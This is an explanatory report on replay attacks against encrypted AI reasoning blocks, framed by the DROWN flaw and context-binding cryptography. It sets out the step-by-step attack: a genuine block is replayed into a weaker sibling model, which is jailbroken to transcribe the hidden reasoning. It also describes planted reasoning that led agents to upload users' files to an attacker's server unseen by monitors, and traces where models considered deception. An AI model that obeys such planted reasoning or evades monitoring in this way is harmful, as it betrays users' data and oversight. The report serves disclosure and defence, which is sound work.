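Almost half of the 11.4 million exposed web servers, about 5.5 million, didn't accept SSLv2. Their owners could have tested them for SSLv2, found nothing and concluded that they were safe. On port 465, four-fifths of the exposed servers didn't accept it. These figures count servers that an attacker could have targeted and don't measure how many attacks took place. They may be somewhat low, because the scan covered only eight ports and would have missed a key that a server used on another port.

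Organisations had ordinary reasons to reuse keys. A certificate is a digital document that links a public key to a website's name, and the blog Cryptography Engineering (2016) explains that people don't like to buy more than one. Aviram and colleagues add that a shared key makes it simpler to spread traffic over several machines, and they suspect that some administrators didn't fully understand what the key was for. After Heartbleed, an earlier flaw that could leak private keys, many organisations replaced their certificates but kept the same keys.

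A bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let an outsider use SSLv2's encryption methods even after an administrator had disabled them. Some administrators who had disabled them probably believed they had already removed the weak deputy. After the researchers reported their findings, OpenSSL's developers made it impossible to set up a server in a way that left it open to DROWN. By 2019 the testing service SSL Labs estimated that 1.2% of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable.

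### Separate keys for separate purposes

Aviram and colleagues conclude that "keys should be single use". If a company's mail server has its own key, its replies over SSLv2 reveal nothing about traffic to the company's website. The clinic could likewise use one key for medical records and another to prove its identity. The identity check then couldn't decrypt a captured record, because it would use the wrong key. Cryptomathic's *Overview of NIST Key Management Recommendations on Key Types and Crypto Periods* gives the same rule and adds that it limits the damage from a stolen key.

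The drawback is that somebody has to create, store and eventually replace more keys. Anderson observes that organisations often get this work wrong because they leave it until last. Software can reduce the work by deriving many keys from one master secret, combining the secret with the name of each key's purpose, but the master secret then needs very good protection.

Using separate keys and certificates for web and mail servers only partly protected websites from DROWN. It could help against an outsider who only recorded traffic, but some servers had a further flaw that made the attack fast enough to use during a live connection. An outsider who could interfere with the connection might then present the mail server's certificate to the browser. The browser would accept it if the name matched, because certificates named the site but not the protocol, and Aviram and colleagues found no widely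 supported way to add the protocol. The browser would then encrypt its secret for the mail server's key, and the outsider could use the mail server's replies to work out the secret before the connection timed out.

Separate purposes don't remove every kind of sharing. Two patients of one clinic, for example, use the same service for the same purpose, and the clinic must still keep them from reading each other's records.

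### Tying data to its context

Context binding deals with this by tying encrypted data to the user, session or purpose it was made for. The usual tool is authenticated encryption with associated data. McGrew (2008) set out a standard interface for it in *Authenticated Encryption*, and lists its four inputs in a later document: a secret key, the text to protect, a number called a nonce that is normally different for each message, and the associated data. The associated data is a label that the encryption doesn't hide. The output includes a check value, or tag, that depends on the label, the key and the encrypted text.

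Suppose the clinic's website gives each patient an encrypted file of test results to keep on their phone. To see the results, the patient logs in and sends the file back, and the website decrypts it. The website encrypts every file with the same key. When it makes the file for patient 17, it enters "patient 17" as the associated data.

Patient 42 gets hold of a copy of this file, logs in and sends it to the website. The website knows from the login that it is dealing with patient 42, so it enters "patient 42" as the associated data when it tries to decrypt the file. It recalculates the tag with this label, finds that the result doesn't match the tag in the file, and rejects the file without showing any of it. In symbols, with *K* for the key, *N* for the nonce and *C* for the encrypted file including its tag:

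- Decrypt(*K*, *N*, "patient 17", *C*) = the test results
- Decrypt(*K*, *N*, "patient 42", *C*) = an error

Patient 42 can't get around this by changing the file's label, because a new label needs a new tag, and only someone with the key can calculate one. The documentation for MirageOS's *Mirage_crypto.AEAD*, a module for this kind of encryption, likewise says that associated data prevents "the same ciphertext being used at a different location".

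Without the label, authenticated encryption would show only that the file was genuine, and the website would open it for any patient who sent it in. The label names the file's owner, and the website can check that name against the patient's login.

The website has to get the label from a source the outsider doesn't control. If it took the patient number from the request, patient 42 could write "17". The label must also cover every difference that matters. A file bound only to "patient 17" would still open if patient 17 sent last year's results to a specialist's booking system that expected this year's, so the clinic would have to add the date and purpose to the label and have the booking system check that both are what it expects.

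Designers can also bind signatures to their context. Canetti and colleagues describe a flaw in a very early version of SSL, in which a client proved its identity by signing the session's key and a challenge from the server. The signature didn't cover whether the session used weak or strong encryption. An intruder who broke the key of a weak session could start a strong one with the same key, pass the server's challenge to the real client and use the client's signature to get in. In later versions, the parties signed a digest of all the messages they had exchanged, so a signature from one session didn't work in another. Anderson gives a general rule that the meaning of a message should depend only on its content, so anything important should be explicit in it. This rule would also have spoiled the gold-coin fraud, because the visitor's phone would have displayed and signed the words "buy ten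 gold coins", giving the visitor a fair chance to refuse.

A capability works for whoever has it, which is why a customer can pass one to a compiler. With context binding, patient 17's file works only in patient 17's account, no matter how many people have copies. This makes binding the better protection for data that an outsider may already have captured, but it doesn't help if someone steals patient 17's password or persuades patient 17 to open the file and read out the results.

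Binding also interferes with legitimate uses. If the clinic merges with another and gives its patients new numbers, their old files will stop opening unless the website keeps a record of the old numbers. If the website binds each file to a single login session, patients can't open their results the next day. A narrower context limits where an outsider can use a captured file, but it also limits the owner. AI providers face the same tradeoff when they decide how tightly to bind encrypted reasoning to a conversation.

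## How were weaker AI models made to read out the hidden reasoning of stronger ones?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypted their models' reasoning, but until the summer of 2026 a customer could send a piece of it back in a different conversation, and in most cases another model from the same provider could use it. Panfilov and colleagues recovered the text by sending encrypted reasoning to the same provider's cheaper models.

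### Why providers hide reasoning and still send it out

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, in which they break the problem into steps, try out ideas and drop the ones that fail. Providers used to let users read these traces, but the three companies now show at most a summary.

Their main commercial worry is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. A reasoning trace gives the other model much more to learn from than an answer alone, because it includes the steps that led to the answer. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that suggests how much this helps. Zhang's team collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to 10,000 prompts and had a separate model guess the hidden reasoning from the answers and summaries. A small open model trained on these guesses scored 76.0% on a set of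 mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone. Genuine traces might have helped more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models, often through networks of fraudulent accounts.

Providers also have a safety reason to hide traces. Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers but are wary of penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, because the model might learn to disguise its thinking and become harder to monitor. A trace can therefore contain harmful details that the answer leaves out. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for traces and need them to notice when an agent is going wrong.

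An agent often needs its earlier reasoning, but the model keeps no memory between requests. This complicates the obvious way to hide a trace, which is to keep it on the provider's own computers. Suppose a customer's agent is booking a trip. It compares dates and prices, decides to search for Tuesday flights, and stops while the customer's software runs the search. The software then sends the results in a new request. Without the trace, the model would have to work out again why it chose Tuesday, and it might settle on a different plan.

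Storing every customer's trace between the two requests would cost the provider money and complicate the system. Some customers also choose a "zero data retention" mode, in which the provider isn't supposed to keep their data. Providers therefore send the trace to the customer's software as a reasoning block, an encrypted copy that the software returns with the next request. The server decrypts the block, and the model continues from where it stopped.

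The blocks use authenticated encryption, like the clinic's files of test results. Customers can't read a block, and they can't write false thoughts for the model because the server rejects any block that has been altered. Depending on the provider, the block also has a header that can list the model, the format version and the encryption key. The providers could also have bound each block to a customer and a conversation, as the clinic bound its file to patient 17. Panfilov and colleagues found it "unclear" why they hadn't.

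### Green's replays

The cryptographer Matthew Green discovered the blocks by accident. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), he describes setting up an AI agent and getting an error message about a signature in a "thinking" block. He couldn't see why anyone would sign a model's thoughts, so he spent a weekend finding out, using an AI coding agent to run the experiments.

Green first tried to tamper with the encrypted data, but every change produced an error. He then succeeded with replay, which means resending a captured message unchanged in a setting it wasn't made for. OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers accepted old encrypted blocks in the wrong order, in new sessions and in different accounts. OpenAI's models also accepted blocks from one another, though Anthropic's were "fussy" about this.

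Green inferred from these results that each provider was probably using a single global key. If every account had its own key, a block from one account should have failed the server's check in another. A server could instead hold many keys and use a block's header to find the right one, but an outsider would gain just as much, because the server would still open any genuine block for anyone who sent it. A global key also matters to customers who have chosen zero data retention, because the secrecy of everyone's reasoning then depends on one key that the provider seldom changes.

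A server may accept a block without the model using its contents, and in most of Green's trials the model showed no sign of having read the block. In one trial, however, he had an OpenAI model reason about a social security number, then replayed the block in a new session under a different account. The new output included the same number, although nobody had asked for it, and mentioned someone called Mike, whom Green couldn't place.

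He got little further with replay. When he asked a model to think about a secret but not reveal it, the model mostly complied, even after he moved the block to a new session. He was still convinced that some wording would extract such secrets, but he couldn't find it, and he published the post partly so that someone else could try.

Green had more success with a method that needed no replay. When a model reasons for longer, its block is longer, the provider counts more tokens and the answer takes more time. He put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model to keep it from users. Then, as a user, he asked the model to do an easy calculation if a certain bit of the secret was 0 and a very long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the amount of reasoning revealed the bit. He demonstrated this on an eight-bit secret, with ten trials per bit. Better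 encryption wouldn't prevent this leak, because an outsider can measure the response time without handling a block.

Green reported both findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce his results, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in replays or side channels (indirect clues such as length and timing), but that it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. Panfilov and colleagues later attributed this position to "the providers", but by Green's account only Anthropic took it.

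Green thought Anthropic's decision was mostly fine, and it was defensible on the evidence he had in May. He had shown that blocks worked in other sessions and accounts, but the only thing he had extracted from one was a number he had put in himself. He still advised both companies to stop this, even though he couldn't say what harm might follow. Similarly, many server owners had left SSLv2 switched on because they saw no harm in it, until DROWN showed how an outsider could use it.

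### From replay to extraction

Green's post inspired Panfilov and colleagues to look for a working attack. Their most important step was choosing which model would read the blocks. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they looked for the least capable model that could still use the blocks they wanted to read.

The researchers distinguish three ways a block can work outside its original setting, and providers had ordinary reasons to allow at least two of them.

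- **Cross-session compatibility** means that a block works in a different conversation. Customers benefit when they edit or shorten a long conversation. An outsider can use it to put a block into a conversation written for the purpose of extracting its contents.
- **Cross-user compatibility** means that a block works for someone other than the customer who received it. An outsider can then use blocks that other people have published, for example in the logs of their agents.
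- **Cross-model compatibility** means that a block works in a different model. A customer can switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task without losing the reasoning so far, and an outsider can choose which model to persuade.

An outsider needs the first and the third to read the reasoning behind answers to their own questions. They also need the second to read the reasoning behind answers to another customer's questions.

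The attack on Anthropic's models shows how these fit together. Panfilov and colleagues illustrate it with a small arithmetic problem.

1. The outsider asks Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, for the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. The model reasons about the question and answers that it is 5003. The outsider receives this answer along with an encrypted block.
2. The outsider starts a new conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap sibling, and attaches the block without changing it.
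3. Anthropic's server checks the block and finds that it is genuine. It decrypts the block and gives the reasoning to Haiku as part of the text that Haiku will continue.
4. The outsider asks Haiku to transcribe the reasoning, with a jailbreak to overcome any training it has against doing so. Haiku writes out Opus's attempts to divide the number by 3, 7, 11 and so on, as part of an ordinary answer.

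The protected data here is the reasoning trace, the outsider is the customer, and the deputy is the server and Haiku together. The server can decrypt the trace with the key, but it doesn't show customers the result. Haiku never handles the key, but it works from the decrypted text and writes answers that customers can read. The two form a decryption oracle only in combination.

Anthropic's server checked that the block was genuine but not that it belonged in the conversation. The operating system at Tymshare made a similar mistake when it checked the compiler's permission but not whether the customer was entitled to the billing file.

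Unlike the person with the stolen-looking box, the customer had every right to hold the block. The provider had handed it over and expected the customer to keep it and send it back. The customer had also paid for the reasoning inside it, but did not have permission to read it.

Opus is involved only in the first step of the attack, when it receives an ordinary question that it has no reason to refuse. Someone who tried to get the reasoning from Opus directly would have to overcome its refusal training, then get past filters for suspicious requests and for hidden reasoning in the output. An outsider who uses the sibling faces only the sibling's weaker protection. A provider that monitors its strongest model for suspicious requests would notice nothing, and an outsider who starts with blocks that somebody else has published sends that model no requests at all.

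### Which models could read which blocks

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested which models could use one another's blocks. They counted a pair as compatible only if the second model responded to the block's contents, a stricter test than whether the server accepted the block.

| Model that wrote the block | Models that could use it |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 only |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 | All five, and Fable 5 |
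| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra or Luna | All three |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or o4-mini | The model that wrote it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| Any of six Gemini models | All six |

Claude was more permissive in these results than Green's experience two months earlier suggested. Anthropic may have changed its system in between. Green may also have put the blocks where the second model would ignore them, because some models discard reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation.

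Fable 5 could use the other Claude models' reasoning blocks, but none of them could use its own. An outsider therefore couldn't get Fable's reasoning through Haiku and would have had to extract it from Fable itself. This shows that Anthropic's system could already keep one model's blocks from the rest of the family while the other models shared theirs.

OpenAI's rule was also one-way, but it depended on the model's generation. The GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from older models, which suits customers who upgrade mid-project, but older models couldn't use blocks from GPT-5.6. An outsider with a block from Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the company's flagship, therefore needed one of the three GPT-5.6 models to read it. Panfilov and colleagues chose Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three to run. But OpenAI had launched Luna together with Sol, under what it described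 as its most robust safeguards yet.

Anthropic's rule let Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, read blocks from the newer and far stronger Opus 4.8, and Haiku was far easier to persuade than Luna. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) likewise describes OpenAI as the hardest of the three providers to attack. Luna and Haiku also differ in their training, so the comparison can't show how much of the difficulty came from OpenAI's compatibility rule. But that rule did prevent every older model from reading GPT-5.6 blocks, and one of those models might well have been easier to persuade.

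For Google's models, Panfilov and colleagues used Gemini Robotics 1.6, a robotics model. They preferred it to the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite because it could also use blocks from the older Gemini 2.5 series. All six models in the Gemini test could read the same blocks, so a security team worried about leaks from Google's best general model would have had to check all six, including the robotics model, which it might not think to start with.

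### How closely the copies matched the originals

Only the provider can see the original reasoning trace, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a sibling model has copied it correctly. Panfilov and colleagues therefore compared the length of each copy with that of the original, which is known because providers charge for reasoning by the token and report how many tokens each trace contains.

The researchers gave each source model 120 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and noted the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported for each. A sibling model then transcribed the hidden reasoning. To measure the transcript's length, they sent it as ordinary input to the source model and recorded the provider's token count. They used the source model because different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. They then divided the transcript's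 count by the original's, so a 7,900-token transcript of 8,000 tokens of reasoning would have a ratio of about 0.99.

Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of transcript length to original length was 1.00 for all three providers. Depending on the provider, 82% to 89% of the transcripts were within 5% of the original length. The tests covered 17 models, six each from Anthropic and OpenAI and five from Google, but not Fable 5. The transcripts were about five times as long as the summaries that providers show customers.

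These figures make it unlikely that the siblings condensed the reasoning or made it up. Condensed text would have been much shorter than the original. A sibling that made the reasoning up would have had no information about the original's length, and the originals ranged from very short to more than 10,000 tokens. The match in length across that range is good evidence that the siblings were working through the actual contents of the blocks.

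A matching length doesn't prove that the text is verbatim. A sibling could swap a number or sentence for another of the same length without changing the count, or skip a passage in one place and add a similar amount elsewhere. The 5% margin allows larger errors, since in an 8,000-token trace it amounts to 400 tokens, or several paragraphs. Panfilov and colleagues call the siblings "fuzzy" decoders because a language model's output is partly random, whereas ordinary decryption either returns the exact original text or fails. They accept that they couldn't verify every token. They also assume that the providers' counts are exact, which seems reasonable because customers are billed by them.

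The OpenAI result needs extra caution because the attackers made several attempts at each block and kept the best. If they judged the attempts partly by length, the ones they kept would have a ratio closer to 1 than a typical attempt would. The same ratio would then be weaker evidence of Luna's accuracy than of Haiku's.

The content of the transcripts is further evidence that Haiku drew on the block. In the basic attack on Claude, the request to Haiku contained the block but not the original question. If Haiku wrote about the right programming problem, it must have got the details from the block. This confirms the substance of a transcript more than its wording.

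The best evidence that the transcripts preserve the original wording is how strange some of them are. One that Luna made from a GPT-5 block drops articles and verbs and includes the phrase "We need need comply". A model paraphrasing the reasoning would probably have tidied this up. Panfilov and colleagues also note that Schoen and colleagues described similar oddities in 2025, before anyone used this method to obtain traces. However, Luna belongs to the same family as GPT-5 and may have the same habits in its own hidden reasoning, so it could have introduced a few of the oddities itself.

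A more direct test would be to have a strong model include a long random string in its reasoning and see whether the sibling reproduces it exactly. Green's trial with the social security number was a small version of this. A provider that still had the original traces could compare them with the sibling's output.

Outsiders can no longer repeat the original test because the providers had blocked the attack by August 2026. Panfilov and colleagues, who spent about $30,000 on model access for all their experiments, had told the providers about it before publishing. Becker tried the attack that month and it failed, but he then found another way to get at OpenAI's traces, and the company closed it in October. The published results therefore describe the systems as they were in early July. All the providers acknowledged the report and changed their systems quickly, which is some evidence that they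 found the attack real.

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the transcripts are close enough to treat as the originals. How safe that is depends on how they are used. For distillation, small errors hardly matter, since even Zhang's guessed traces improved the model that learned from them. They matter more to researchers who use transcripts to study how a model thinks. In one transcript, Opus 4.8 gives the correct answer to a competition problem before doing any of the work, while the official summary describes an orderly solution. That finding depends on a few words, and if Haiku had added them by mistake, the transcript's length would barely have changed. Accuracy matters most for passwords and access keys, because a single wrong character can make them useless. Some of these turned up in blocks that developers had published.

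## What damage did the exposed reasoning do?

Researchers found passwords, access keys and personal details in encrypted reasoning that developers had posted online. An outsider could have taken this data, but the finding is not evidence that anyone did. OpenAI has described a real attack in July 2026 that was apparently meant to copy its models.

### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish their agents' logs so that others can check or repeat the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected logs of 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and models. They then used sibling models to decode the 315,320 reasoning blocks in those logs. About three-quarters of the blocks came from OpenAI's models and the rest from Anthropic's.

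Claude Haiku 4.5 then searched the decoded text for anything that might be private. It flagged 27,165 blocks, but many held only placeholders, such as a dummy key in example code. In a second check, a language model looked for items with the form of a real password, key or personal detail, and confirmed at least one in each of 1,028 blocks, or 0.3% of all blocks. These blocks came from 328 sessions, or 4.9% of all sessions. The share of sessions is much higher because an average session had 47 blocks, and a single block can expose private data. For a developer deciding whether to publish a log, the share of sessions is the relevant figure.

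The true figures could be higher or lower. The second check reached a verdict on only 6,950 of the flagged blocks. If the rest contained real secrets at the same rate, the total would be about 4,000 blocks, or 1.3%, but those 6,950 may not have been typical. However, the check's instructions were to count doubtful items as real and ignore any claim that a key had been revoked, so some of the keys it counted may no longer have worked.

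The study gives several totals, which differ mainly in whether they include sessions from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to test models. Some benchmarks give the agent an invented person's name, address and payment card for tasks such as booking a flight, and nobody is harmed when those details leak. The table counts each distinct item once and adds up the study's narrower categories.

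| Type of item | All sessions | Without benchmarks | Without benchmarks, found only in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Subtotal | 912 | 681 | 59 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The study's headline figures of 367 personal details and 182 credentials, and its total of 912, therefore include items from invented people. The comparable total for genuine users is 681, not 704, because the 704 includes the "other" category, which the 912 leaves out.

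Many of the 704 items, such as the 279 file and repository paths, would be of little use to an outsider. The 126 credentials matter most. They include 33 passwords and 62 API keys, which let a program use a service in the owner's name. The benchmark sessions may contain a few more real credentials that belonged to the people running the tests.

A sibling model can also miscopy a key. The researchers could partly check for this in 156 published sessions from a web-browsing benchmark, because they could look up the details of the benchmark's invented person. The decoded reasoning of both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained the person's name, street address and email. Only Opus's contained a password or session token, though GPT-5.5 may never have written one in its reasoning. So a sibling model can copy real values correctly, but a long string of random characters is harder to copy than a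 street address.

Of the 704 items, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the log. The attack newly exposed the other 64, including 11 API keys, three access tokens and two passwords. Panfilov and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. A developer may have deleted an item from the visible text before publishing the log but been unable to delete it from the block. Or the agent may have retrieved the item from its memory, so it never appeared in the conversation.

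The figure of 64 understates the problem for careful developers, because most developers in the sample had left their secrets in the visible text. If they had all cleaned that text perfectly, all 704 items would still have been in the blocks.

Asking the agent to remove sensitive values can make things worse, because the model rereads the conversation and lists those values in its hidden reasoning. In one session, the coding model GPT-5.2 Codex wrote out the API keys that needed to be removed before the developer published a repository. The developer could then check the visible text, find it clean and publish it along with a new encrypted copy of the keys. In another session, after a user pasted a key into the chat, Haiku 4.5's reasoning repeated almost the whole key and then concluded that the answer should not repeat it.

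The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them and reported their findings to Hugging Face and to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Taking a log offline doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded, so only the provider can make the encrypted blocks in those copies unreadable, by retiring the old encryption keys. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones. This seems likely, since people tend to publish logs they consider harmless, but an outsider would first have to obtain the private logs.

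### Harmful details and planted instructions

The researchers also demonstrated two kinds of misuse on blocks they had made themselves. In the first, they adapted a request from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, so that Claude Opus 4.8 would think about why some cars are easy to steal but answer only with advice for car makers. The answer was harmless, but the decoded reasoning named vulnerable makes and described the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

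A filter that checks only the answer would have missed this. But much of what the reasoning contained was already well known, and a single example about car theft doesn't show how often reasoning contains details that are both dangerous and hard to find elsewhere. The demonstration is stronger evidence that the gap exists than that anyone could use it to do serious harm.

The second kind of misuse works in the opposite direction, with the outsider putting a block of reasoning into the victim's session. The victim's own agent then becomes the confused deputy. Authenticated encryption is meant to prevent this, but the researchers had a model write the reasoning, so the block was genuine and the server accepted it.

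In a small test, a block from OpenAI's o4-mini was planted in a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol was asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation. Sol's script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. In a longer test, a block from Haiku 4.5 was planted near the end of a published research session. When Opus 4.7 continued the session, it kept a file of notes on its methods and uploaded the file to the attacker's server after every change.

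Models treat their own earlier reasoning as a record of what they have already decided, so a planted thought may be more persuasive than the same instruction in untrusted text such as a web page. It is also harder to notice, because neither the user nor a monitoring program that reads the visible conversation can see it. However, Panfilov and colleagues don't give a success rate for either test, and the attack works only on someone who continues a stranger's session. People have a reason to do that, since continuing a long research run is cheaper than repeating it.

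### The July 2026 campaign

Other people were apparently using a similar method on a larger scale while the researchers ran their tests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked a model in another conversation to transcribe it.

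*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that activity was low at first and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day. At the peak, each account sent an average of only four of these prompts, so limiting requests per account would have done little to stop the operation.

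According to OpenAI, the operators didn't break its encryption or get direct access to stored conversations. It describes the harm as the loss of its models' reasoning and doesn't report that the operators took other customers' data. The figures count attempts, so they don't show how many traces the operators obtained or whether anyone trained a model on them. In their experiment, Zhang and colleagues improved a small model with guessed reasoning for 10,000 prompts. Two days of extraction at the July peak could have yielded about as many genuine traces, but only if most attempts worked. Panfilov and colleagues sometimes needed dozens of attempts to get a single OpenAI trace.

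OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but says it is unclear whether the rest was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told him it was withholding further details for security reasons. His outlet, CyberScoop, asked Moonshot for comment, but his article, published the same day as OpenAI's, contains no reply.

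OpenAI can see payment details, network addresses and the content of requests, so it may well have good evidence. But it competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot check its claim. The figures for the campaign are easier to accept than the attribution, partly because independent researchers had shown that the method worked.

On 9 September, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected earlier American allegations of distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique. Given the timing, the ministry was not responding to the specific claim about July.

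OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its checks on new ones and fixed the bug that let users move reasoning between conversations. Becker later found a route that the fix did not cover, through compaction, the process that shortens long conversations. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that a flaw in this process let reasoning traces move between models.

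### What stolen reasoning is worth

Decoding is cheap, at an estimated $720 for 10,000 traces. Panfilov and colleagues, who made the estimate, assume that each request to Haiku 4.5 uses 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output. At Haiku's standard prices, the 120 million input tokens cost $120 ($1 per million) and the 120 million output tokens cost $600 ($5 per million).

The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the reasoning. An outsider who starts with their own questions has to pay for the stronger model's answers, at a higher price per token. Someone who collects published blocks avoids that expense but can't choose the questions. Failed attempts also add to the cost, especially with OpenAI's models. Still, the researchers spent $30,000 in total, including the work on more than 315,000 published blocks, so those blocks cost less than ten cents each on average.

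It is harder to say how much a competitor gains. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argues for protecting exact reasoning traces in particular. O’Shei reports the experiment behind this, in which OpenAI trained models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries. This fits Zhang's result and suggests the stolen text is more useful for training than the summaries customers already receive. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and a gain on selected tasks doesn't show how much stolen traces would help a company that already has strong models and other training data.

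### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude?

By July 2026, American officials were accusing Moonshot of copying US models to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported on 23 July that researchers saw a lack of evidence for this. The campaign against OpenAI peaked the next day, so the traces taken then can't have contributed to K3, which was already under discussion. Any stolen reasoning in K3's training must have been extracted earlier.

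Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of such copying in K3's behaviour. K3 is an open model, which anyone can download and run, so the researchers could write the start of its reasoning themselves. For each of 30 difficult exam questions, they gave K3 the first 1% of Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning, often only a few words. K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer.

The researchers then measured how many words and short phrases K3's answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. They drew batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, kept the closest match in each batch and averaged the four scores. As a control, they did the same with Inkling, another open model. They also had K3 and Inkling start from each other's reasoning and compared each answer with the other model's.

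| Model that answered | Source of the opening | Science and maths, without and with the opening | Other subjects, without and with the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160, 0.305 | 0.203, 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205, 0.217 | 0.239, 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337, 0.359 | 0.263, 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411, 0.414 | 0.306, 0.320 |

When K3 received Opus's opening, its answers moved closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions. Only K3's shifts toward Opus remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Inkling did not shift significantly toward Opus, so Claude's reasoning doesn't seem to draw every model toward Claude's style. K3 also doesn't seem to imitate whatever opening it receives, because it did not shift significantly toward Inkling.

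A related test examined the style of the reasoning on 90 problems. Given a four-word opening from Opus, K3 and GLM-5.2, another open model, used typical Opus phrases in their reasoning, which neither did without the opening. Four words can't teach a model a new style, so they probably cue one that it picked up in training. But an opening from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, also brought out some of Opus's phrases in K3, so part of the effect isn't specific to Claude's reasoning.

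Even if a model learned its style from Claude, it may not have learned it from hidden reasoning. Claude's ordinary answers are widely available online, and older models showed their reasoning openly. eSecurity Planet reports that in February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is true, Moonshot could have collected plenty of Claude's writing without decoding any blocks.

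Panfilov and colleagues say their analysis can't establish that distillation occurred. They tested a small set of problems, the decoded traces may contain errors, and they didn't control how other companies ran the models. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, said in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that "there's no proof". The controls make coincidence an unlikely explanation for K3's similarity to Opus, but they can't show where the similarity came from.

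### Whom did the encryption serve?

Encryption gave providers some protection against copying, at least until outsiders learned to get around it. It also let a model reason about a dangerous subject without revealing the details, which Panfilov and colleagues consider a benefit. OpenAI treats distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. According to O'Shei, the company is concerned about skills such as offensive security, which attackers can use as well as defenders. Someone who copies those skills into another model can leave out the original's safeguards.

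Customers benefited less from the encryption. Their passwords and personal details could end up in text that they couldn't read, search or edit, but that a stranger could decode. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that such a design "provides neither privacy nor security". Encryption did hide these secrets from casual readers of published logs. But if the reasoning had been readable, the developer could have seen the secrets and removed them before publishing. With encrypted blocks, the only safe choice is to delete every block, and anyone who continues the session then has to do without the earlier reasoning.

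Customers also have to rely on the provider's summaries to learn how a model reached its answer. The researchers compared 33 summaries with the decoded reasoning on competition maths problems. In nine of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before working it out, and eight of the nine summaries accurately showed this. Other summaries were much less useful. One summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no mathematics and described only how to format the reply.

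In the decoded traces, Panfilov and colleagues found examples of illegible reasoning and of models considering deception in ordinary use. Previously, only the providers could have looked for such problems, and access to the full text would let many more people do so. The researchers suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which competitors have less reason to copy.

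Providers of the newest models can't show customers the reasoning while hiding it from competitors, because a competitor can open an account like anyone else. Providers could delete the reasoning after each answer, as some already allow, but agents would then lose track of longer tasks.

The conflict is less severe over personal data. Panfilov and colleagues argue that providers should at least tell customers when hidden reasoning contains personal information. A warning that a block contains a password would hardly help a competitor, but it would show a developer which block to remove before publishing the log.

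## Can encrypted reasoning be tied to the conversation it came from?

Encrypted reasoning can largely be tied to the conversation it came from. OpenAI began doing this in November 2026, using the same idea as the clinic's label for patient 17. But customers have good reasons to change a conversation after the model has reasoned about it, and a server can't easily tell these changes from an attack.

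Panfilov and colleagues propose several defences. Providers could bind each reasoning block to its user and session, keep it from other models, retire the keys that protect old blocks, or store the reasoning themselves. They could also train models to refuse to transcribe reasoning. The proposal includes no experiments to show how well these defences would work.

### Binding a block to its user and session

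The simplest defence is to put the customer's account number in the block's associated data, so that the server rejects the block if another account sends it. The server needs no database for this, because it already identifies the account making each request.

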